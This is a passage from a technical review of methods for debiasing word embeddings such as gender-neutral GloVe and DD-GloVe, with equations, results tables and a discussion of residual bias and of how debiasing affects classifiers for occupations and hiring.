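Ω_M and Ω_F are the male and female words. Because of the minus sign, a wider gap gives a lower loss. Nothing in the formula limits the gap, but Zhao and colleagues keep every entry of a vector between −1 and 1 during training, so the two groups should settle near opposite ends of that range. In an alternative version, male words have a target of 1 and female words a target of −1, and the loss is the squared distance from the target.

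*J_E* keeps neutral words at right angles to the gender direction in the ordinary part of the vector:

$$J_E=\sum_{w\in\Omega_N}\left(v_g\cdot w^{(a)}\right)^2,\qquad v_g=\frac{1}{|\Omega'|}\sum_{(w_m,w_f)\in\Omega'}\left(w_m^{(a)}-w_f^{(a)}\right)$$

Ω_N is the set of neutral words and Ω′ is a list of gender pairs. The direction *v_g* changes as the vectors change, but Zhao and colleagues recalculate it only at the start of each pass through the data to save computation. They set both weights, *λ_d* and *λ_e*, to 0.8 and found in early tests that the exact values made little difference.

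The ordinary GloVe loss still uses the whole vector, so the reserved coordinate can carry information that *J_E* keeps out of the rest. In the surname example, if "garcia" were at 1 on a reserved coordinate and "nelson" at −1, a value of about 0.69 for "housekeeper" as a neighbour would supply the entire 1.39. "Housekeeper" would then be neutral in the ordinary coordinates but still clearly associated with Hispanic surnames in the reserved one. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern for gender, with "housekeeper" and "doctor" leaning towards different genders on the reserved coordinate. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 review, lists the option to keep or drop this coordinate as an advantage, but job titles can be neutral only if the user drops it.

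### How well it worked for gender

Zhao and colleagues compared their vectors with ordinary GloVe and with a version debiased using Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing method. They trained all the vectors on a 2017 copy of the English Wikipedia. Every result in this table concerns gender.

| Test | GloVe | Hard-debiased GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the gender component in job titles | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
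| Picks a pair like "waiter" and "waitress" as the match for "he" and "she" | 80.2% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Same test, with pairs left out of the seeds | 57.5% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy on Google's general analogy test | 70.8% | 70.8% | 68.9% |
| Gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences | 30.2 | 15.7 | 20.5 |

The last row gives results for a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous." The gap is the difference in F1 score between sentences in which the pronoun fits the job's stereotype and the same sentences with the pronoun switched. Removing the reserved coordinate from gender-neutral GloVe reduced the gap from 20.5 to 16.1.

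Hard debiasing removed more of the gender component from job titles than gender-neutral GloVe did, and it did about as well on the pronoun test. The strength of gender-neutral GloVe is that it still distinguishes words whose meaning includes gender. It also did this for pairs outside the seed lists, though that test had only 40 questions, all built from two pairs.

A later test using first names was less favourable. *Learning Bias-reduced Word Embeddings Using Dictionary Definitions* (An, Liu and Zhang, 2022) trained gender-neutral GloVe again and dropped the reserved coordinate before running WEAT. The effect size linking male names with careers and female names with family was 1.80, compared with 1.74 in ordinary GloVe. For names and words about mathematics and the arts, it was 1.18, compared with 1.07. Effect sizes can stay high when the underlying gap shrinks, so the method may have reduced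 bias more than these numbers suggest. Still, they are no evidence that neutrality between "he" and "she" extends to first names such as John and Amy.

One possible reason is that first names differ along their own direction, which only partly overlaps with the direction between the pronouns. That would be a serious problem for race, because names are the main seed words available and no list can include them all. An and colleagues also found that a clustering program could still separate words with male and female associations almost perfectly.

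### Extending the method to several racial groups

Zhao and colleagues write that their approach can work for other attributes, but they tested only gender. The extension to race below is derived from their equations and has no experimental support.

Each group needs its own seed list, which brings all the problems of choosing names or labels. The seeds do not have to form pairs. *v_g* depends only on which words are on each list, because the average of the differences between paired words equals the difference between the two lists' averages.

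Finding neutral words is harder for race than for gender. A researcher can use a dictionary to confirm that "accountant" has no racial meaning, but not to identify "garcia" as a Hispanic surname. If training treated every word outside the seed lists as neutral, it would penalize group information in "Mexico", "Spanish" and any Hispanic surname missing from the lists. It is safer to apply the penalty only to a chosen list, such as job titles and character traits, and train other words with the ordinary GloVe loss. Words like "mason" and "baker", which are both surnames and trades, can't be on both the seed and neutral lists.

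**Reserved coordinates.** Two groups can be placed at opposite ends of one coordinate, but a third must go somewhere on the same line. If White names have a target of −1, Asian names 0 and Hispanic names 1, the vectors represent Asian Americans as halfway between the other two groups, which is meaningless. Adding up the distances between all pairs of groups, by analogy with the original *J_D*, doesn't solve this. On a line, that total is always twice the distance between the two outermost groups, so the third could be anywhere between them.

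Two coordinates solve the problem by placing the groups at the corners of a triangle:

$$c_1=(1,0),\qquad c_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad c_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Each corner is √3, or about 1.73, from the other two. The loss then pulls the reserved part of each seed word towards its group's corner:

$$J_D=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{w\in S_k}\left\lVert c_k-w^{(g)}\right\rVert^2$$

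Here *S*ₖ is the seed list for group *k*, and *n*ₖ is the number of words on it. Dividing by *n*ₖ stops a long list from outweighing a short one. In general, *m* groups need *m* − 1 coordinates, so four groups would need three, with each group at a corner of a tetrahedron.

**The neutrality penalty.** Let *μ*ₖ be the group vector for group *k*, calculated from the ordinary part of its seed words' vectors, and let *μ̄* be the mean of all the group vectors. The penalty compares each neutral word with every group's deviation from that mean:

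$$J_E=\sum_{w\in\Omega_N}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(w^{(a)}\cdot(\mu_k-\bar\mu)\right)^2$$

The penalty equals zero only if every neutral word has the same dot product with all the group vectors. With two groups, it is half of Zhao and colleagues' penalty, so doubling *λ_e* makes the two equal.

Measuring from the mean penalizes a lean towards any group equally, whereas a White baseline would penalize a lean towards White names more. Suppose a job's dot product is 1 with one group and 0 with the other two. Measured from the mean, the penalty is 0.67 whichever group the job leans towards. If the penalty instead measured how far the other groups differ from the White group, it would be 2 for a lean towards White names and 1 for a lean towards Asian or Hispanic names.

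### Equal dot products can leave unequal cosines

When the penalty is zero, the dot products are equal, but many applications compare vectors by cosine, which also depends on the vectors' lengths. In an invented example with three ordinary coordinates, training moves "housekeeper" from (0.8, 0, 0.6) to (1, 0, 0), and its penalty falls from 0.23 to zero.

| Group | Group vector | Length | Dot product before | Dot product after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
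|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | (0.3, 0.16, 0) | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Hispanic | (0.3, 0, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Asian | (0.3, 0, −0.72) | 0.78 | −0.19 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.38 |

Before training, "housekeeper" is closest to the Hispanic names. After training, it has the same dot product with all three groups, but its cosine is highest for the White names because their group vector is the shortest. A program that ranks names by cosine would still treat the groups differently, but in a different order.

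Rescaling the group vectors to length 1 before calculating their mean and deviations solves this, because a zero penalty then makes a word's cosines with all the groups equal. In the example, "housekeeper" would move to about (0.77, −0.63, −0.10), where its cosine with each group is 0.39. Its dot products with the original group vectors would no longer be equal, so the penalty should use the same measure as the application, whether cosine or dot product.

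Unequal vector lengths could still make one group appear closer to the entire list of occupations on Garg and colleagues' distance score, but the ranking of those occupations should lose most of its connection with race.

The penalty applies to each list's average, so even with equal cosines, a job could still be closer to "garcia" than to "ruiz". The penalty doesn't control names outside the lists. It also leaves group information in the names' vectors, which clustered by race in Swinger and colleagues' search and again in *What's in a Name?* (2019), a study of online biographies and occupations. Hiring software that uses race-neutral vectors for job titles could therefore still predict applicants' race from their names, although the training would make that information less useful for matching a person to a job.

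### Has anyone tried it?

No published study appears to have trained a race-neutral version of GloVe, or of a similar static embedding, and reported how close occupations were to each racial or ethnic group before and after, so we can't compare seed lists, text collections or scores for the full method. The most similar experiments either measured something other than jobs or covered only gender.

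*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) tested whether bias in word vectors predicts bias in applications. It used word2vec and fastText vectors trained on Twitter posts, and varied the amount of bias by changing the balance of the training data and by using an algorithm that adjusts relations between chosen words. For race, the study compared White-sounding and African-American-sounding names with hateful and harmless words, so it doesn't show what would happen to occupations.

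Another approach changes the training text instead of the training objective. *It's All in the Name* (2019) swaps gendered words in the text and has a separate procedure for first names. The study covers only gender, but the GloVe equations show why this approach could also work for race. If a program exchanged Hispanic and White surnames in a random half of the documents, each job would occur about equally often near both kinds of surname. The logarithm of the ratio would then be close to zero, and ordinary training would produce job vectors that are nearly neutral with respect to those surnames. However, the text would become less accurate, and "housekeeper" could still pick up ethnic associations from words the program had not swapped, such as "Mexican".

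McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, adjusts the word co-occurrence counts used to train GloVe. The method estimates how much each document contributes to a WEAT score, then gives less weight to documents that raise the score and more to those that lower it. On 17 million words from the Simple English Wikipedia, it modestly reduced the effect size linking science with male words and the arts with female words, from 0.577 to 0.461 averaged over ten runs. The method adjusts only the vectors of words in the test, so the reduction may not extend to other words. Applying it to race and occupations would also require repeating the process for each set of groups and jobs.

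A direct trial would have to compare ordinary and race-neutral vectors trained on the same text, with the same number of dimensions. It should use different names for training and testing. It should also report scores for every job and group, because an average over all groups could hide a remaining gap, as it did in some post hoc experiments.

### DD-GloVe and its dictionary definitions

The closest published attempt is DD-GloVe, which An and colleagues trained once to reduce gender bias and once to reduce racial bias. They assume that dictionary definitions are more neutral than ordinary text. Of 40 occupations with strong gender stereotypes, 39 had definitions without gendered words. An and colleagues don't report the same check for race.

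DD-GloVe computes a definition vector, *s*(*w*), for each word *w* by averaging the vectors of the words in its definition, leaving out very common ones such as "the". Four losses use *s*(*w*) in different ways.

The *orthogonal loss* discourages anything in a word's vector that its definition does not support:

$$J_{\text{ortho}}=(\phi\cdot w)^2,\qquad \phi=w-\frac{w\cdot s(w)}{s(w)\cdot s(w)}\,s(w)$$

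The vector *φ* is the component of *w* perpendicular to the definition. Since *φ·w* equals the squared length of *φ*, the loss grows with the fourth power of that length. Because the loss isn't specific to any group, it can reduce several kinds of bias at once, but it can also remove meaning that the definition omits.

The *projection loss* targets one kind of bias. If *g* is the direction between two groups, the loss compares the word's component along *g* with that of its definition:

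$$J_{\text{proj}}=\left\lVert\frac{w\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g-\frac{s(w)\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g\right\rVert_1$$

The vector for a job title should therefore lose its racial association if the title's definition has none. Words whose definitions refer to a group can keep theirs, so nobody has to compile a list of neutral words.

The *definition loss*, ‖*w* − *s*(*w*)‖₁, brings the whole vector closer to the definition and mainly helps to preserve meaning.

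The *bias-aware GloVe loss* multiplies the weight of each word pair in the ordinary objective by

$$f'=1-\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(u(w))\,\operatorname{sgn}(u(\tilde w))\,\max(d(w),d(\tilde w))$$

Here *u* is a word's cosine with one initial seed word minus its cosine with the other, and *d* is the distance between that value and the definition's. An and colleagues set *α* to 0.4. If the larger *d* in a pair is 0.2, the pair's weight falls to 0.92 when both words lean towards the same group and rises to 1.08 when they lean in opposite directions. An and colleagues compare this to balancing the counts, but it changes only how important it is for the dot products to match the counts, not the counts themselves.

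To find the direction *g*, the researcher supplies one pair of seed words, such as "she" and "he". The program measures how much closer each dictionary definition is to one seed's definition than to the other's. It then averages the vectors of the words at each extreme and subtracts one average from the other. For gender, it chose 30 words per side. The female list included "actress" and "nun", but also "pilipinas", the Filipino name for the Philippines. The male list included "chicano", a word for a Mexican American man or boy, so the gender direction contained some ethnic information.

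### DD-GloVe's results for race

For the racial version, An and colleagues started with the seed words "black" and "white". They updated the list repeatedly during training because fewer words have definitions related to race. They published the full seed lists for gender but not for race. Since both starting words are also colours, some of the seeds may have had little to do with people.

The choice of starting words can greatly affect the measured bias. In the gender version, starting with "she" and "he" gave an effect size of 1.25 on the test of names and careers, while "woman" and "man" gave 1.69, close to the 1.74 of ordinary GloVe. An and colleagues explain that "man" has broad definitions, including "a human being of either sex". The definitions of "black" and "white" are probably at least as varied.

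All the vectors in the next table come from Wikipedia text. The test is the WEAT that compares how strongly European American and African American names are associated with pleasantness, so it involves no occupations.

| Vectors | Bias the method was aimed at | Effect size for race | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | None | 1.18 | 0.003 |
| Double-Hard Debias (post hoc) | Gender | 1.06 | 0.008 |
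| Gender-neutral GloVe | Gender | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| DD-GloVe, gender version | Gender | 1.01 | 0.011 |
| Dictionary-based debiasing (post hoc) | No particular group | 0.82 | 0.033 |
| DD-GloVe, race version | Race | 0.80 | 0.037 |

The racial version of DD-GloVe reduced the effect size by about a third. The remaining effect is still large by the usual convention and statistically significant. Not all of the reduction came from targeting race, since the gender version also lowered the racial effect size, to 1.01. The general-purpose orthogonal loss probably explains most of the gender version's improvement, because the effect size returned to 1.17 when An and colleagues removed that loss.

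An and colleagues argue for training from scratch because definition vectors taken from finished embeddings are themselves biased. Their gender results support this. On the test of names and careers, DD-GloVe scored 1.25 and post hoc dictionary debiasing scored 1.68. But for race, the two methods scored 0.80 and 0.82, a negligible difference for a test with short lists of names. Karve and colleagues' post hoc conceptor roughly halved the effect in GloVe on the same kind of test. The comparison is rough because they started from different GloVe vectors, but it doesn't suggest that retraining works better for race.

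It is also somewhat unclear which words changed. The vocabulary had 400,000 words, but only 92,140 had definitions, and the projection loss treats undefined words as ones that should be neutral. Most first names probably had no definition. Training would then reduce the racial difference between "Jamal" and "Greg" directly, which could lower the test score without changing the vectors for jobs. Reducing that difference would help an application that compares applicants' names with job titles, but it would also remove information that a study of discrimination might need.

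An and colleagues checked that the debiased vectors still worked for analogies, sorting words into categories and classifying documents. The published analogy scores match those of the gender version, so it is unclear how much racial debiasing reduces the vectors' general quality. The method uses a single pair of opposite seeds, so it leaves out Asian and Hispanic Americans unless someone adapts it as described above for gender-neutral GloVe.

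### What retraining costs

Training-time debiasing requires the original text, which can run to billions of words, or at least the table of counts. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained one set of GloVe vectors on 11.9 billion words and punctuation marks from Wikipedia and news reports, and another on 220 billion from websites, books and Reddit. The 300-dimensional vectors took 100 passes over the counts. Carlson et al. don't report any debiasing step.

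The word pairs need to be counted only once. The Stanford NLP Group, which maintains GloVe, says this initial count can take a lot of computation but later training passes are much faster. A researcher who wants to try new seed lists or a different *λ_e* can reuse the same counts, whereas methods that swap names in the text require a new count. Training on larger collections also takes somewhat less computation per word, because the number of word pairs grows more slowly than the text. Pennington and colleagues estimate that ten times as much text produces about six times as many pairs to fit.

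Post hoc methods adjust vectors that have already been trained. A researcher can download finished GloVe vectors (about 1.6 gigabytes for either of the new 300-dimensional sets) and apply the method that Manzini and colleagues designed for several racial groups. If a company later wants to include another group, it can start again from the same file, whereas with training-time debiasing it would have to retrain the whole embedding.

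Some existing vectors, such as the original 2014 GloVe release, cannot be retrained exactly. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that the release did not document precisely which versions of its texts were used or how they were prepared. Anyone testing race-neutral training therefore has to train an ordinary embedding on the same text as well, or differences in the text could look like effects of debiasing. Retraining does add newer words that could serve as group labels. The 2024 vectors include "latinx", "bipoc" and "aapi" (Asian American and Pacific Islander), which were missing from the corresponding 2014 sets.

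Zhao and colleagues have published their code, seed lists and trained gender-neutral vectors, so users who want only gender neutrality don't have to train their own. No comparable race-neutral vectors seem to be available.

The best argument for reserving part of the vector for group information, despite the drawbacks, is that it can preserve information with legitimate uses. Zhao and colleagues object that hard debiasing permanently deletes gender information that medicine and social science may need. Deleting racial information could cause the same problem. A researcher studying unequal access to health care might want to know which clinics or illnesses a text collection links with Black patients, while a recruiter should have no use for the equivalent links with jobs. The researcher could keep the reserved coordinates, and the recruiter could drop them. DD-GloVe doesn't allow this choice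 because it has no separate coordinates for the information that its losses remove.

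## What bias remains after debiasing

Residual bias is the group information that a program can still recover from word vectors after debiasing. Debiasing can make "housekeeper" equally similar to every group's seed words, but it hardly changes most of the distances between "housekeeper" and other words, such as "janitor" and "professor". Most of the evidence for residual bias concerns gender, with a little on religion and ethnicity.

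### Why stereotyped jobs stay together

Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of *c*, and their components along the bias direction are *a* and *b*. Removing that direction and rescaling the vectors changes their cosine to

$$c'=\frac{c-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

In this invented example, "housekeeper" and "janitor" each have a component of 0.2 towards Hispanic surnames, and "professor" has a component of 0.2 in the opposite direction.

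| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| housekeeper and janitor | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| housekeeper and professor | 0.20 | 0.25 |

After debiasing, none of the three job words is closer to one group than to the other, but "housekeeper" is still much closer to "janitor" than to "professor". "Housekeeper" and "janitor" share neighbours such as "cleaning" and "wages", and removing the surname direction leaves most of that overlap in place.

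A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, can use this. Suppose a company trains CV-screening software on past decisions in which recruiters rejected many Hispanic applicants, many of whom had worked as housekeepers. The software can learn to mark down CVs that mention "housekeeper". Because "janitor" lies near "housekeeper" in the embedding, the software will also tend to mark down CVs that mention "janitor", even without using surnames.

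### Gonen and Goldberg's tests

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender bias remains in word embeddings after debiasing. "Nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg tested the Google News vectors after Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing, and Zhao and colleagues' gender-neutral GloVe. They compared these with the original Google News vectors and an ordinary GloVe embedding trained on the same text as the gender-neutral one. They defined a word's original bias as its component along the line between "he" and "she" in the comparison vectors, and left out words that are gendered by definition.

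The clustering test used a standard algorithm to sort the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters without gender labels. The neighbour test correlated each word's original bias with the number of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male. The classifier test trained a program on 1,000 strongly biased words, then used it to predict the original lean of 4,000 others.

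| Test (gender only) | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, job titles | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

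Guessing would give about 50% in the first and last rows. Of the two debiased embeddings, Gender-neutral GloVe has less distinct clusters, but a classifier recovers more gender information from it, so which method works better depends on the test.

Gonen and Goldberg also ran WEAT with first names, because both methods already handle words like "girl" and "her" well. In both debiased embeddings, male names were still significantly closer to words for careers, mathematics and science, and female names to words for family and the arts. They conclude that the methods mostly hide gender bias, and that nobody should rely on them for gender-neutral modelling.

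*The SAME score* (2022) argues that the clusters might instead reflect incomplete debiasing, or differences between words that have nothing to do with gender. Gonen and Goldberg's examples lend the second explanation some support. The most male-leaning words include "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female-leaning ones include "petite" and "bra", so an algorithm could separate them by telling sport from clothing. The neighbour test on job titles is harder to explain this way because it covers a whole list of occupations, not just the most male- and female-leaning words.

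For someone screening CVs, the reason for the clusters matters less than whether they help to predict an applicant's gender or race. But removing the clusters completely would also remove the information that nurses and caregivers do similar work, and vectors without it would be of little use for matching people to jobs. As long as similar jobs employ similar groups of people, useful vectors will probably contain some residual bias.

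The amount of bias detected also depends on the classifier used. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) repeated the experiment on more embeddings, again for gender. After iterative nullspace projection, which removes one direction after another, a linear classifier did little better than chance, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 75% accuracy.

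### The same check for religion and race

Manzini and colleagues adapted the neighbour test to several groups, but published results for religion, not race. For each of the words "jew", "christian" and "muslim", they took the direction from the average of the three vectors to that word's vector. They then counted how many of each job title's 100 nearest neighbours leaned towards the group, and correlated this count with the job title's own lean before debiasing.

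| Group word | No debiasing | One direction removed | Two directions removed | Three directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jew | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.718 | 0.736 |
| christian | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| muslim | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.712 |

Removing two directions worked better than removing one, and removing a third made almost no difference, as expected with three group words. But every correlation stayed above 0.7, so jobs that were biased towards a religion before debiasing mostly kept neighbours with the same bias. These results don't show whether removing a larger subspace would weaken the same pattern for race.

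*A Multibias-mitigated and Sentiment Knowledge Enriched Transformer for Debiasing* (2022) included race in a clustering test on GloVe. The clusters matched the words' racial lean only about half the time even before debiasing, and the figure did not fall significantly afterwards. The researchers suggest that racial bias is more implicit in text, but their word list may instead have failed to isolate race well. Either way, the test can't show whether debiasing worked, because its result was near chance from the start.

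### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilot

Dwyer and colleagues obtained a clearer result for ethnicity. They tested three static embeddings (GloVe, word2vec and one from the software library spaCy) and single-word vectors from BERT, SBERT and GPT-2. They applied hard debiasing for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background, one after another, so the final vectors reflect all six rounds.

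They then trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased vectors to predict the direction of each word's original bias, and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was above 77% for every characteristic, including ethnicity, in every embedding, and reached 92% for gender in GloVe.

The pairs that defined ethnicity included "migrant" and "citizen", "asian" and "european", "developing" and "developed", and "brown" and "white". None contained the word "black". The classifier therefore recovered a mixture of migration, geography and ethnicity. This mixture was still linked to work, since "laborers" and "farmworkers" were among the words closest to the "migrant" end in both GloVe and word2vec.

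Debiasing did worse on the analogy test. Dwyer and colleagues used the six embeddings to complete analogies such as "white is to educated as black is to …" and judged whether the answers were stereotyped. Debiasing raised the number of biased answers about ethnicity from 10 to 32 out of 96. The number fell only for gender, from 15 to 14.

Debiasing seems to have damaged the vectors generally, which may explain why biased answers about race rose. In GloVe, nonsensical answers doubled from 33 to 66 out of 95, and the debiased vectors often gave the same word for many different analogies. The spaCy vectors gave "unemployed" for 10 of the 15 analogies about rich and poor. A mismatch in word pairs seems a less likely explanation. The race analogies compared "white" with "black", while the debiasing had paired "white" with "brown", but the disability and class analogies used pairs from the debiasing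 lists, and biased answers still rose from 28 to 78 for disability and from 19 to 54 for class.

Debiasing looked much more effective when measured with WEAT. The effect size for the association between ethnicity and attitudes to risk fell from 1.06 to −0.01 in GloVe and from 0.77 to 0.04 in word2vec. However, the test used the same ethnicity words as the debiasing, so a drop to nearly zero is unsurprising.

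Dwyer and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures all the bias, that hard debiasing is unreliable, and that bias needs to be evaluated in the context of each application. They also suggest examining the text used to train the vectors. The pilot did not test any applications, and the research note does not set expectations for firms.

### When debiased vectors make decisions less equal

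Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested debiased vectors in neural networks trained to identify people's occupations from about 397,000 online biographies covering 28 occupations. An occupation's true positive rate is the share of people in it whom the network identifies correctly. The researchers measured bias as the gap between women's and men's rates, averaged over the occupations.

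A second classifier was trained to guess a person's gender from the network's internal representation of the biography. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time.

| GloVe vectors | Occupation accuracy | Gap between women and men | Accuracy of guessing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Original, with gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
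| Hard-debiased | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strongly debiased | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Hard debiasing widened the gap. Prost and colleagues explain that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and that in ordinary vectors the small, noisy gender components of these words obscure the clear signal from words like "she". Hard debiasing removes the noise but leaves the signal, so the network can more easily identify gender and link it to occupations.

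Their remedy, strong debiasing, treats every word as neutral. It removes the gender direction even from "he" and "she", then gives both words the same vector. This reduced the gap by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. Giving the paired words the same vector accounted for most of the reduction, and on its own reduced the gap to 8.0 points. Removing the direction from every word without that step increased the gap to 10.3 points.

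These results cover only gender, but the same thing could happen with race. If debiasing removes racial associations from job titles but leaves them in surnames, the surnames become a clearer signal of race. The equivalent of strong debiasing would give the same vector to "garcia", "nelson" and every other name the program might encounter.

### A result for race from changing the classifier

*What's in a Name?* reduced racial gaps in decisions without altering any word vectors. The researchers added a penalty to the classifier's training objective:

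$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big\lVert\operatorname{Cov}_c(p,n)\big\rVert$$

Here 𝓛 is the ordinary loss, *C* is the set of occupations, *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to a person's true occupation, and *n* is the average of the vectors for the person's first and last names. The penalty grows when the classifier does better for some kinds of names than for others among people in the same occupation. The penalty uses the names only during training.

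When predicting from income records who earned more than $50,000 a year, the penalty reduced the gap in true positive rates between White and non-White people from 12.0 to 8.0 points and the gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points. The average true positive rate fell only from 79.5% to 79.0%. The records contained no names, so the researchers assigned each person a first name that matched their race and gender, which probably made the names more informative than real ones. On the online biographies, the penalty also reduced both gaps with almost no loss in the true positive rate, although the researchers had to infer race from names.

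This is some of the better evidence that changing how a model is trained can make decisions about occupations more equal by race. The method depends on racial information in the name vectors, so removing that information first would weaken the penalty.

### Equality by doing worse for everyone

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) argue that debiasing should reduce the gap substantially without lowering the true positive rate of the group that did worse before. They tested four techniques on the same kind of biographies, again looking only at gender. Of these, only iterative nullspace projection alters the vectors.

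| Technique | Accuracy | Gap between women and men | Women's true positive rate | Men's true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 15.7 | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Adjusting the classifier to equalise true positive rates | 72.8% | 12.0 | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Separate classifiers for women and men | 79.9% | 15.6 | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Adding training text with gendered words swapped | 79.8% | 14.2 | 80.6% | 78.5% |
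| Iterative nullspace projection | 78.1% | 12.1 | 78.9% | 76.8% |

The gap here is a root mean square over the 28 occupations, so large gaps count more. The two techniques that narrowed it most also lowered the true positive rates of both women and men. The other two lowered these rates by at most 0.2 points, too little to count as much of a harm, but separate classifiers also hardly changed the gap. No technique met both of Zhu and colleagues' conditions in more than half of the occupations.

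The overall gap can mislead, as results for single occupations show. With iterative nullspace projection, the true positive rate for female surgeons rose from 36.1% to 42.6%, while the rate for male surgeons fell from 62.4% to 58.3%. Among nurses, the rate fell from 80.5% to 75.5% for women and from 70.4% to 67.7% for men, so the gap narrowed only because the rate for women fell more. If the program decided who saw an advertisement for a nursing job, both male and female nurses would be less likely to see it after debiasing.

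### Whether embedding scores predict biased decisions

Embedding scores would be an easier substitute for such tests if they predicted how an application behaves. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) deliberately increased or decreased the bias in word2vec and fastText vectors. They then compared the vectors' WEAT scores with bias in programs that used the vectors to identify whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech.

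Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between bias scores for word embeddings and bias in applications that held across tasks, languages and embeddings. The clearest correlation was a moderate one for pronouns with word2vec, and it disappeared with fastText. Most of the experiments concerned gender. The experiment closest to ethnicity compared names associated with migrants and non-migrants in Spanish, and its bias scores did not reliably predict how well a program detected hate speech against migrants. The researchers recommend testing applications for bias directly.

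*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* objects that the two kinds of test often measured different biases. How strongly an embedding associates mathematics with men and the arts with women, for example, has little to do with whether a program matches "physician" with "he" more often than with "she". The researchers repeated the experiment using the pronouns and job titles from the pronoun test itself. Across 45 versions of each embedding, the correlation between WEAT and the program's gender bias rose from close to zero with the standard word lists to between 0.83 and 0.91.

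For race, even with matched words, WEAT scores did not significantly predict the difference in how well hate-speech detectors worked on White-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets. The researchers suggest that this is because the pronoun test depends directly on how a job relates to a pronoun, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Hiring software that ranks people by similarity is probably more like the pronoun test, and a classifier that processes a whole CV is probably more like the hate-speech detector.

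The text used for measurement matters in contextual models too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a gender measure that had correlated strongly with bias in applications, and found almost no relationship (r-squared of 0.025) when the measure was applied to a different dataset. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current language models and found only a weak, non-significant correlation (0.20) between how strongly a model linked Chilean surnames with social status and how much those surnames affected its decisions.

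Better scores after debiasing may not lead to fairer decisions. Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, designed a method to break up the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found. The method did significantly better than existing ones on several tests of the word vectors, but achieved only a limited reduction in gender bias in an application.

### When a partial reduction is useful

Debiasing word vectors can reduce bias in applications even if a classifier can still recover gender from the vectors. Strong debiasing reduced the gender gap in Prost and colleagues' classifier by about a quarter, and hard debiasing roughly halved the gap in Zhao and colleagues' pronoun test. Most applications don't need gender to be unrecoverable, so the remaining gender information isn't enough reason to reject either method.

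The argument for partial reduction is strongest when software uses similarity directly. If a search engine ranks applicants by the cosine between a job title and the words in their profiles, it has no later training stage that could relearn an association from past decisions. Reducing the differences in cosine should then reduce the differences in ranking, provided the researcher debiased the words the search engine compares. Even then, a good bias score doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In the matched pronoun experiment, vectors with a WEAT score of zero still produced an F1 gap of about 0.1.

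When a classifier trained on past decisions uses the vectors, their bias score is a poor guide to the classifier's bias. The debiasing has to cover names and other group words as well as job titles, or it may make group membership easier to detect. The developer also needs to compare each group's error rates before and after debiasing, because a narrower gap between groups may only mean that the classifier has become worse for everyone.

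These conditions remain largely untested for race. Dwyer and colleagues tested only vectors, while *What's in a Name?* tested decisions without changing the vectors. Neither study shows whether removing race from the vectors for job titles would make a hiring program treat applicants more equally.

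## Whether debiasing built for some groups helps others

Most debiasing methods start from a word list for each group, so they are designed to protect only the listed groups. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* found 28 papers on bias in word embeddings in an April 2019 search. Of these, 26 covered gender and 15 covered race or ethnicity, while few or none covered religion, age or sexual orientation. The usual racial lists cover White, Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans. They include no words specific to Roma applicants in Slovakia or Māori applicants in New Zealand, who would benefit only if removing one group's bias also reduced another's.

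### What removing a Black–White direction does to other groups

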